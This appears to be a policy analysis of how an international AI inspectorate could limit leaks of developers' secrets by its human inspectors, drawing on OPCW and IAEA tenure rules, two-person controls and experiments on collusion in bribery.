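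Baker and colleagues point out that a developer already accepts some risk of bribery when it keeps secrets in its own data centre. It could not reasonably demand that inspectors be safer than its employees, but it could object that they are more dangerous. Suppose that 2,000 employees can see a company's most valuable code and that one in 1,000 secretly works for a rival state. The company then has two spies. If ten inspectors join them and a quarter are intelligence officers, the share the Senate estimated for Soviet UN staff, there are two or three more. A very small team could therefore double the risk, although every number here except the Senate's is invented.

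The company would also have less power over a spy on that team. It can dismiss an employee and ask prosecutors to investigate, as happened with Ding, but international officials usually have legal immunity for their official acts. Stealing a trade secret is not an official act, but the inspector's employer might dispute that she had stolen anything, and she could return home before anyone settled the dispute.

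## Rotation, limits on tenure and rules after service

An inspectorate can decide where an inspector works, how long she stays and, to some extent, what she may do when she leaves. Each of these controls addresses a different risk and has its own drawback, though people often call all three "rotation".

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving inspectors between sites | Capture, in which an inspector grows too close to the people she inspects | Each inspector sees more sites and knows each one less well |
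| Capping total years of service | An entrenched agent, who rises in the organization and serves another master for decades | Expertise leaves, and more people leave with secrets |
| Restricting what former inspectors may do or say | Secrets carried home | Hard to enforce once the inspector is home |

### Moving inspectors between sites

Most of the evidence on rotation concerns bribery. In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate officials in jobs prone to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Each student played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds, under instructions that never mentioned bribery.

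1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers.
2. The official could refuse the offer or accept it and receive three times the amount. If she accepted, both players ran a 0.3 per cent risk of losing all their earnings and dropping out, which stood for getting caught.
3. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players.

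A selfish official would take the bribe and still decide honestly, since the corrupt decision cost her 6 talers. A firm that expected this would offer nothing, so bribery could work only if the firm and the official trusted each other.

Abbink compared 18 pairs who had played together throughout an earlier experiment with 54 new players whose partners changed at random every round. Firms offered an average of 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 with changing partners. Officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3 per cent of rounds in the fixed pairs and 14.3 per cent with changing partners. In the fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more on average after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. The difference was 1.20 talers with changing partners, because a firm could not reward the official who had helped it.

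A later experiment, *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation again reduced corrupt decisions, this time because officials accepted fewer bribes. Just as many firms offered bribes as without rotation. Abbink's officials, by contrast, had refused bribes about as often with rotation as without it. It is encouraging that both experiments found fewer corrupt decisions, although no real inspectorate can give an official a new partner every day. Abbink also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the cost of training and the loss of familiarity with the work.

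Rotation works in these games because it breaks up the relationship that makes bribery worthwhile. An inspector who acts out of allegiance to her home state doesn't need to trust a plant manager to repay her, and her relationship with that state lasts her whole career, however often she changes sites. Rotating her would only let her see more sites. Abbink's game has no player like the home state, so its results apply to an inspector whom a developer might bribe or befriend, but hardly at all to one who reports to her own government.

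Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors inside AI organizations, modeled on the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission has traditionally limited these inspectors to seven years at one plant. An AI auditor who moved to a new developer every two years would know the methods of three competing developers after six years. An inspectorate could reduce the risk of leaks between rivals by moving auditors between teams at the same developer, though the auditors would still mix with the same company's staff.

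### Limits on total service

A spy who joins an inspectorate at 30 and stays until retirement may end up choosing who inspects which country. If tenure is capped at seven years, few people can gain that much influence, and a home state that always wants a source inside has to keep placing new people.

The OPCW adopted a seven-year limit on tenure in 1999. To apply it, the OPCW (2003) ordered that an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year. It called itself a "non-career organisation" but gave no detailed argument for the cap, and the 2003 decision does not mention spies. Regular departures benefit member states with few nationals on the staff by freeing posts for them, and the OPCW's decisions on tenure repeatedly mention the need to recruit widely.

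Staff also have no guarantee of serving the full seven years. The OPCW's vacancy notice for a *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer*, for example, offers a two-year contract with six months' probation. Someone on such a contract needs several renewals to reach the limit, and each renewal decision gives managers, and any government that can influence them, a chance to end the job.

The IAEA applies a looser version. Its Statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum, and inspectors typically start on three-year contracts. Seven years is the normal limit for professional staff, but in June 2025 the agency expected fewer than a third of its regular professionals to leave within that time.

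The OPCW has had trouble with its stricter rule. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached the end of their tenure in 2023, and 21 of them led inspection teams. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, so roughly a third left in one year, when a steady turnover of one-seventh would have meant about 14. Turnover is uneven because inspectors hired together reach the tenure limit together. The pandemic made it harder to replace those who left, because junior inspectors had made too few visits to gain the necessary experience.

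Member states have responded with a series of exceptions.

| Decision | Who may serve longer | Extra time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Current staff | One year at a time, up to three | 10 posts |
| 2024 | Former inspectors, after a break | Up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| 2025 | Former staff, normally after a three-year break | Another seven-year term, once only | 20 posts |

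The OPCW (2023) restricted extensions to cases where a particular job needed continuity. The OPCW (2025) went furthest, now allowing a person to serve 14 years in two seven-year periods. In July 2025, the OPCW reported that the cap on tenure still made it hard to maintain the right mix of specialists, plan for succession and stay ready for emergency missions.

Secretariats want to keep their staff, so their complaints about tenure limits deserve some suspicion. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) also limits tenure, and its *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy* calls the agency "very vulnerable to losing valuable institutional knowledge". The OPCW's case against its limit is stronger because its member states, which made the rule and benefit from the vacancies, have agreed to relax it several times.

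A chemist who hopes to return to the OPCW after the three-year break must earn a living in the meantime, quite possibly in a ministry or state laboratory at home. The break can therefore leave him with more recent ties to his government than a colleague who never left.

### How many people learn the secrets

Short terms keep inspectors from becoming entrenched, but they also mean that more inspectors return home. The number of people who serve over a given period is roughly the number of posts multiplied by the length of the period and divided by the length of each term. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical inspectorate with 100 posts.

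| Length of service | People over 14 years | Leaving each year | People who left in the past two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 467 | 33 | 67 |
| 7 years | 200 | 14 | 29 |
| 14 years | 100 | 7 | 14 |

Suppose every inspector learns the same secret, which stays valuable for all 14 years, and one in 500 inspectors (an invented figure) would pass it on. The chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent with 100 inspectors, 33 per cent with 200 and 61 per cent with 467.

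The sum exaggerates the difference for some secrets. The inspectors do 1,400 years of work in total in every case, so each inspector learns more when they serve longer. A training method that fits in a sentence can leak through anyone who has heard it, so the number of people matters most. Working out a country's computing capacity takes many visits, so long service is the greater risk for that kind of secret. But a home state can also combine what five returning short-term inspectors each saw.

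For an AI inspectorate, the number of people leaving is probably a greater danger than entrenchment, because so many of the secrets are easy to remember and even junior inspectors can hear them. That favours service longer than three years, with other safeguards against entrenchment, such as limits on how long anyone may run a section or assign inspectors.

### What former inspectors may say

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires all staff, including inspectors, to sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Another clause forbids them to disclose confidential information at any time after they leave. A former inspector who discloses confidential information in the sixth year still breaks the treaty's rule, but his secrecy agreement has expired, which would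 probably make him harder to prosecute.

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), a breach can involve not only disclosing information but also using it for personal advantage or to benefit someone else. On paper, at least, this covers a chemist who applies another country's process in his next job without telling anyone about it.

Enforcement is much weaker than the rules. The Director-General must investigate any breach that a member state alleges. If the person responsible has already left, the OPCW can censure them in writing, refuse ever to employ them again, or take away financial entitlements such as those in its staff savings fund. The employment ban would mean little to someone who had completed the maximum seven years, but the OPCW now makes exceptions to that cap and rehires people, which has given some former staff a reason to follow the rules.

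Only a national court can imprison a former inspector for disclosing a secret. The Director-General may first have to waive his immunity, which can continue after he leaves for acts he carried out on duty. OPCW policy reserves waivers for serious breaches in which the organisation has established who was responsible and that damage followed. A state with jurisdiction then has to prosecute, and the policy leaves each state to decide whether its law applies. If the former inspector is in his home country and gave the secret to its government, that same government would have to prosecute him.

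The inspected state could charge him, and perhaps the Netherlands, where the OPCW is based, could too. But they would need to have him in custody, and many countries do not extradite their citizens. Member states must help the OPCW only "to the extent possible". The Director-General can take a state's conduct to the Executive Council, and a commission of 20 people nominated by states can consider a dispute between a member state and the OPCW. The commission's recommendations are not binding, though two states in dispute can agree in advance to accept its ruling. A company that lost a secret could not recover its losses from the OPCW, because the annex exempts the organization from liability for its staff's breaches.

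A former inspector whose home state protects him is therefore safe from punishment as long as he stays there and doesn't want his old job back. An AI agreement could require every member to make such leaks a crime, which would deter people who sell secrets against their government's wishes but would do nothing about a government that asked for the secrets.

### How quickly AI secrets lose value

A restriction that lasts only a few years may be enough if the secrets become outdated within that time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chemical weapons, for which the 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, with AI, whose capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. On that estimate, the OPCW's five years would cover between two and a half and ten cycles.

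However, methods differ from capabilities, and a method can outlast many models that use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer's 7.2-fold saving in computation equalled about two years of ordinary progress. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months. A secret method that halves the computation needed for training would therefore give a rival about eight months' progress, and after a two-year wait the rival may well have made up the difference by other means.

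Methods vary widely around the average. The transformer is nine years old, and a rival that did not know about it would still gain a great deal from learning of it today. Stolen methods can also add to a rival's own progress. A two-year wait would probably remove most of the value of routine improvements, but it might not protect the few most important ideas. A five-year wait would be safer, but an engineer who left the field for that long would have trouble finding work in it again.

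### The pull of the companies

A company may tempt a former inspector more than her government does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million, roughly 4 to 37 times as much. The gap would be smaller for younger recruits, but arms inspectors have never had alternatives that pay this much.

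A future employer can attract an inspector's loyalty without contacting her. Near the end of her service, an inspector with no job to return to may hesitate to accuse a company she would like to join. Even if she has a right to her old government post, the company may offer ten times the salary. A tenure cap makes this worse because it turns every inspector into a job seeker by a known date, which the companies can also work out.

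A former employer can also influence an inspector, particularly if she still owns its shares. A finding that stops a large training run might cost her more than several years of her inspector's salary. Her tie to the company can conflict with her loyalty to her home state. An American inspector with shares in a Californian company might shield it from a penalty that her own government wanted. The two loyalties can also reinforce each other, since a government may regard its leading AI company as a national asset.

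Ordinary rules on conflicts of interest would help. An inspectorate could make recruits sell their shares, bar them from inspecting former employers, and require them to report job offers. American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. But there are few frontier developers. If an agreement covered five, an inspector who had worked for one and was discussing a job with another could inspect only three.

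### Paying people to wait or to stay

An inspectorate could pay its former staff to stay out of AI development for a fixed time. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, unlike compliance with a ban on talking. The inspectorate could ask developers for staff lists and penalize any developer that hired a former inspector too soon, even if the inspector's home state refused to act. A secret government project would not appear on any list, and a former inspector could still talk to friends in the industry. But she would have to leak deliberately, without the daily pressure of meetings in which colleagues proposed ideas she knew would fail.

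The cost falls as service gets longer. With two-year waits, the imaginary inspectorate would be paying 29 former inspectors at any time if people served seven years, and 67 if they served three. At $130,000 each, this comes to about $3.7 million or $8.7 million a year. Few engineers who could earn $500,000 elsewhere would accept so little, and many would refuse to become inspectors. Matching the $500,000 would cost about $14 million or $33 million a year.

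Former inspectors could spend the waiting period training recruits and writing procedures, without learning new secrets. This would reduce the loss of expertise that the OPCW complains about. The OPCW already uses rehired inspectors as mentors, but they return to inspection work and so keep learning secrets.

Career posts at market pay would address the problem earlier by giving people less reason to leave. In the imaginary inspectorate, 14-year careers would halve the number of people exposed compared with seven-year service. Salaries for 100 inspectors would cost between $50 million and $300 million a year. The OPCW's entire annual budget is €83 million ($91 million), and in November 2026 a quarter of it was missing, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An inspectorate with much higher salaries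 would be even more vulnerable if a large member withheld its share. A levy on AI developers could raise the money, provided no developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad report.

High pay also has little effect on allegiance. An officer planted by a government would accept the salary, and an honest inspector with parents in her home country would still worry about them. Long careers bring back the danger of entrenchment too. An inspector who stays 14 years would go through 7 to 28 of the cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, so she would need constant retraining, some of it inside the laboratories she inspects.

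For these reasons, a seven-year term followed by a paid wait of about two years seems better for most posts. Market pay makes more sense for assessors who read code and data, because they learn the most and there would be few of them.

### Bans on intelligence work

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, offers a precedent for banning inspectors from working for an intelligence service after their inspection work. It rejects anyone who has worked for the CIA, and the CIA has long had a policy against hiring former volunteers for several years after they leave. The United States adopted both rules voluntarily to protect volunteers from suspicion of spying, because that suspicion could ruin the programme.

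An inspectorate has the same interest in reassuring the states it inspects, but its member states would have much more to gain by breaking a ban on their intelligence services hiring former inspectors. Intelligence services don't publish lists of their staff, so outsiders could not check compliance as they could check a developer's payroll. A service could also learn everything it wanted by talking to a former inspector without hiring her. The ban would therefore have to cover debriefings as well as jobs, and states would have to promise not to question former inspectors.

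Extending the ban to people who had worked in intelligence before they became inspectors would exclude some with useful skills. It would have kept Scott Ritter out of UNSCOM, along with the technicians on loan from intelligence agencies whom David Kay defended because they knew how to search a weapons plant. An AI inspectorate might need such people to find a hidden data centre. It could use them for that search but keep them out of the rooms where developers show their code.

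## Two-person rules and mixed-nationality teams

An inspectorate that cannot be sure of an inspector's loyalty can still prevent her from acting alone. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a protected item or carry out a sensitive act alone. Armed forces apply the rule to nuclear weapons. Inspectorates get some of the same protection by sending inspectors in teams, usually with members from more than one country.

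### How the two-person rule works

According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, launching a missile from an American silo requires turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. The two-person rule also applies to ordinary maintenance. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. It is a violation for someone to be alone in such a zone with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if she touches nothing.

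The two-person rule works only if both people can recognize a wrong act. The Air Force requires each person to know the task's safety rules and be able to spot an incorrect step promptly. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires technical knowledge. A guard who watches a technician open a weapon but doesn't understand the work provides very little protection.

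Both people must also stay where they can see what happens. The Air Force allows brief gaps when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible, and someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon.

Finally, the two must not collude. No procedure can guarantee this, but the Air Force has rules that make collusion harder. It checks each person's reliability beforehand and does not pair two people who both have only interim approval. The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot count as the partner of someone inside, and the people who store the tamper-evident seals may not install them. The US Department of Defense also bars from these pairs anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which concerns ways around the controls on a weapon's use. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep anyone who has studied a data centre's security weaknesses out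 of its server hall.

At some allied bases, one member of the pair guarding American weapons may be a foreign national if their country runs an equivalent reliability programme. This is a precedent for mixed-nationality pairs, but only among allies who accept each other's vetting.

American intelligence agencies extended the two-person rule to information in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, copied thousands of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it had about 1,000 such administrators (The Washington Times, 2013). Under the new rule, an administrator could read or move key information only with another administrator present, and it took two people to enter a server room. Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes Alexander as saying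 the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. The deputy defence secretary, Ashton Carter, said the government would also store less data in one place, according to Fox News.

The two-person rule is harder to apply to computer work than to work on warheads. A technician needs minutes to remove a part from a weapon, but an administrator can copy a folder with one short command, so his partner has to read each command before he runs it and know what it does. Two AI inspectors at a developer's terminal would have the same problem. A chip specialist, for example, could not properly supervise a colleague who was reading training code.

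The Daily Dot pointed out that two conspirators could defeat the NSA's two-person rule. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, recruited a friend, his brother and his son as accomplices.

### How inspectorates put teams together

In Iraq in the 1990s, UN and IAEA teams had from three to more than fifty members. Tucker writes that most of the weapons experts came from Russia and nine Western states, including neutral Sweden and Switzerland. He thought broad geographical representation was essential for political reasons, not as a way to make inspectors watch each other.

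A UN team could also come mostly from one country. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, estimates that Americans made up about 90 per cent of the team that raided two Iraqi offices for documents in September 1991, shortly before the stand-off in the parking lot. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, later helped to lead the IAEA's inspections in Iraq.

Routine visits by the IAEA and the OPCW need only a few inspectors. Both organizations recruit from many countries, so even a small team is likely to include more than one nationality. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars some nationalities from challenge inspection teams but does not regulate which inspectors are paired. It requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away for testing, which is similar to the two-person rule.

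IAEA inspectors used a similar safeguard against tampering in 2003, when they copied the computer drives of Iraqi trading companies. French specialists made two identical copies of each drive and left one with Iraq under an IAEA seal. They also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Iraq could therefore have exposed a forgery even if every member of the team had conspired to produce it.

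Conversations are harder to protect. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM brought a contract interpreter to the interview. According to Kelley, Kamel demanded that the man leave the room, saying "He works for me!" If only one member of a team speaks the language, nobody else on the team can tell whether he is translating honestly. An AI inspection team in China would need at least two people who could read technical Chinese.

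### The arithmetic of collusion and exposure

If, for illustration, each inspector has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal and two inspectors' loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Adding a second inspector therefore makes it twenty times less likely that nobody present will object to a theft.

The main argument for mixing nationalities is that two inspectors' loyalties may not be independent, particularly if the same government sent both. If each is disloyal with probability p and the correlation between them is r, the chance that both are disloyal is p² + rp(1 − p). With p at 0.05 and r at 0.5, this is about 2.6 per cent, more than ten times the figure for independent inspectors. If one is disloyal, the chance that the other is too rises from 5 per cent to more than half.

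These figures may understate the benefit, because two disloyal inspectors can steal together only if they are willing to cooperate. An American working secretly for Washington and a Chinese colleague working secretly for Beijing would each want to catch the other.

But while the two-person rule stops copying and tampering that a partner can see, such as plugging in a storage device, it doesn't stop an inspector from memorizing a training method. Any one disloyal team member can leak a secret that fits in memory, so the risk grows with every person added.

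| Team | All members disloyal | At least one member disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 5% | 5% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Two, independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Four, independent | 0.0006% | 18.5% |

The two middle rows show that mixing nationalities makes collusion much rarer but raises the chance of a leak from memory, from 7.4 to 9.75 per cent, because disloyal inspectors are spread across more pairs. A mixed team also gives more governments a possible source, since four inspectors from four countries might pass a secret to four governments rather than one.

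A larger team can weaken the protection against theft as well. Among four independent inspectors, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 1.4 per cent, over five times the chance that both members of a single pair are. If team members choose their own partners, two disloyal inspectors can arrange to work together, so someone else should assign the pairs.

### When two people are more corrupt than one

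The arithmetic treats disloyalty as a fixed trait. Experiments on bribery and cheating suggest that a partner can also change how someone behaves, sometimes for the worse.

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, under which two officials take sensitive decisions together. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich, using a game similar to the one in Abbink's study of rotation. Each group played ten rounds together.

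1. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled.
2. The official could reject the bribe or keep it.
3. An official who kept it could then grant a favour, which earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24.

In some groups, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed too, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

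Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official, 47 per cent with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42 per cent with two who split it. If two officials had each independently agreed a quarter of the time, both would have agreed in only about 6 per cent of cases. The messages help to explain the difference, because talk of profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others. Bribers also offered somewhat more to pairs, but pairs were more corrupt than single officials even when the bribes were equally large.

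Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found a similar effect with dice. One player rolled in private and reported a number, then the other saw the report, rolled in private and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, both players received that many euros. Honest players would have matched 16.7 per cent of the time, but the pairs reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time. People who made both rolls themselves reported matches 55 per cent of the time. In five of the twenty pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and in all five the second player claimed a match every time.

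Results from other experiments are less consistent. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) reports that officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept a bribe than to embezzle money alone, although everyone's payoffs were the same in both cases. It also describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which groups of three offered and accepted more bribes than individuals did. But in *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe made no difference in a single round and reduced bribery over repeated rounds.

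These results probably exaggerate the danger for inspectors. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis covering 10,923 participants, found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, and more when no third party suffered. But it also found that people lie more when their partners lie and as a task goes on. Inspectors who work together for months have much more time to corrupt each other than students in an hour-long experiment.

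In most of these games, both partners profited from the same dishonest act, whereas inspectors from rival states would rarely both want the same leak. Weisel and Shalvi tested a similar case by paying the second player a fixed one euro whatever he reported. Matches fell to about 42 per cent, so separating the partners' interests reduced lying a lot, though many second players still lied to benefit their partner. Nationality also matters less if the bribe comes from a company, since a developer could offer well-paid jobs to both an American and a Chinese inspector in return for overlooking a training run.

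Mixing nationalities may also make inspectors less likely to collude. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler et al., 2020) reports experiments with 1,080 people in which feeling similar to a partner tended to increase dishonesty when the setting drew attention to that relationship. People from different countries may feel less alike at first, but this might not last, since Tucker saw mixed teams in Iraq quickly become close-knit. He valued this closeness because inspectors had to combine their knowledge to judge an ambiguous factory, but it could also make them slower to report one another.

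An inspectorate could reduce the risk of collusion between partners by changing partners often and letting each inspector send a separate, confidential report. In Schikora's experiment, the officials had to decide jointly and could talk each other into corruption. Inspectors who report separately can disagree without first persuading a partner.

### Who was allowed to see bomb designs

The IAEA has sometimes handled nuclear-weapon design information that most of its staff must not see. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) from helping others build a bomb, so letting inspectors from other countries study a weapon design could violate it. The agency therefore restricted such information to nationals of these five states, who might already know how a bomb works.

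In South Africa, which revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, Kelley was the only trained weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll. He spent about 30 days in the field checking the account of the weapons programme, while other inspectors spent hundreds of days accounting for the uranium. This exposed very few people to design information, but nobody else on the team could fully check his work. The agency then lost the files on its daily operations there, and some that turned up in 2008 were shredded.

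Iraq's programme was far larger, and the IAEA relied on borrowed weapons experts. It shared Iraq's full declaration of its nuclear activities only with the five nuclear-weapon states, because some sections could help a bomb-maker. One of those five, the United States, was later the source of a leak, apparently through carelessness. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office published unredacted parts of a draft on a public website, and the IAEA had to ask the United States to take them down.

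The Libyan case is the closest to a two-person rule. Libya disclosed in December 2003 that it had drawings of a nuclear weapon from Pakistan. The IAEA assigned two weapons engineers with clearances from their own governments, Kelley and a French colleague, to examine the drawings. An agency spokesman said the drawings were under IAEA seal and secure, according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*. But Kelley writes that the agency did not want to store them because it had no procedures for protecting them. He and his colleague had one day to study the drawings before these went to secure stores in the United States and Britain, although they remained the IAEA's property.

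Both engineers, one French and one American, could recognize what they saw. But their countries are allies, and neither country had much to learn from another's drawings. The engineers reported only that the drawings showed an arrangement of metal and explosives consistent with a nuclear weapon, and could not tell the IAEA's other members whether the design would work. Most member states therefore had to rely on the two engineers' judgment of the drawings.

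Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA studied how inspectors could verify material from dismantled warheads without learning the warheads' designs. Engineers built "information barriers", devices that would measure an object and reveal only whether it passed. Kelley thinks the two countries might have tolerated loopholes in these devices if they were inspecting only each other, but they judged the risk of revealing designs to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons too great. Neither country has ever used the system.

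This reasoning works less well for AI. A basic bomb design is most valuable to a state that has no bomb, so it is safest to show it to inspectors from states that already have one, whereas a new training method is most useful to states that already have the chips and engineers to use it. American and Chinese inspectors have the most relevant knowledge and may have the least to learn about AI in general, but developers in each country fear the other's government more than any other rival.

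The nuclear practice does suit one kind of AI secret. If a test reveals which questions make a model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, the answers could help a small state or a terrorist group as much as a great power. An inspectorate would have good reason to show them only to a few specialists from countries that already have the knowledge.

### Four possible teams for AI

An inspectorate for AI could combine nationalities in at least four ways. An inspection of a Chinese developer illustrates how they differ, and the same would apply to an American developer with the nationalities reversed.

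The organization could pair inspectors from rival countries, such as an American and a Chinese inspector who are both its employees. The Chinese inspector would readily stop the American from copying a file or planting false evidence, and would quickly notice if the American ignored a violation. But the American could not stop the Chinese inspector from remembering an algorithm, and the Chinese government is the one best placed to use it. The two might also disagree along national lines about whether the developer had broken the rules, which would leave the organization without a finding. China could also prevent the arrangement by refusing American inspectors.

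An inspectorate could use only inspectors from neutral countries, such as Brazil and Switzerland. They would have less reason to favour either side, and their governments could make less direct use of what they learned. But it would be hard to find enough of them. In the invented pool of 100 experts, only six could inspect both countries, and putting two specialists in each of four subjects would take eight, unless some were expert in more than one. If the inspectorate filled the gaps with less qualified people, some pairs would have only one person who understood the code.

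A team can add a neutral inspector to two from rival states, such as a Swiss inspector working with an American and a Chinese one. The neutral can break a tie or confirm what happened in a dispute, and all three are very unlikely to collude. But when the rivals disagree, the outcome depends on one person, and both governments would know whom to pressure or bribe. In one variation, only the neutral would read the code, while the rivals guard the door and search her when she leaves. This would keep the algorithms from the American, but nobody would check the neutral's interpretation of the code.

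If inspectors openly represented their governments, the United States would inspect Chinese developers and China would inspect American ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other this way under the INF Treaty, and the practice is usual in the bilateral agreements that Chennery and colleagues studied. The inspectors would not have dual loyalties, because they would owe nothing to an international organization. China would assume that the American inspectors reported everything to Washington and would show them only what it could safely reveal. That might be enough to count chips but not to check a training method. Other countries would receive two national accounts, which might contradict each other, and no independent finding.

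The risk of a leak depends on the number of foreigners on the team, because a Chinese inspector who reports to Beijing does not give a Chinese developer's secrets to a rival. If each foreign inspector has a 5 per cent chance of disloyalty, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent for the paired rivals, who include one foreigner, and 9.75 per cent for either two neutrals or a rival and a neutral. But the American may well be more likely than a neutral to be disloyal. If the American's chance is 25 per cent, the Senate study's figure for Soviet UN staff, the chance of a leak rises to 25 per cent for the paired rivals and about 29 per cent when a neutral joins them, but stays at 9.75 per cent for two neutrals. If inspectors openly represented their governments, China would have to treat a leak as certain.

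The table rates how well each team would protect a Chinese developer's secrets. The ratings are judgements based on these arguments, since nobody has tried such teams in AI inspections.

| Secret | Rivals paired | Neutrals only | Rivals plus a neutral | Openly national inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very good | Good, if from different states | Very good | Good, if China's searches and escorts are thorough |
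| Training data | Very good for files, poor for the recipe | Good for files, fair for the recipe | Very good for files, poor for the recipe | Good for files; China would withhold the recipe |
| Code | Very good against copying, poor for the main ideas | Good against copying, fair for the main ideas | Very good against copying, poor for the main ideas | China would withhold most of it |
| Algorithmic secrets | Poor | Fair | Poor, unless only the neutral reads them | China would withhold them |
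| Site layout and security weaknesses | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor, though China could plan the route |
| Test results | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |

A team's mix of nationalities matters little for protecting model weights, because searches and device controls provide most of the protection, and a distrustful partner adds to it. The mix matters more for secrets that people can remember. Inspectors from neutral countries are the best choice to read code and algorithms, if the inspectorate can find two who understand the same material. It should send no more than two.

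Counting chips is a better job for American and Chinese inspectors, whether they work in mixed pairs or openly represent their own governments. They have the expertise, and an agreement that limits computing power would require each side to reveal roughly how many chips it has anyway. Inspections would still reveal some information about China's sites, but China could move sensitive equipment and choose the inspectors' route before they arrived.
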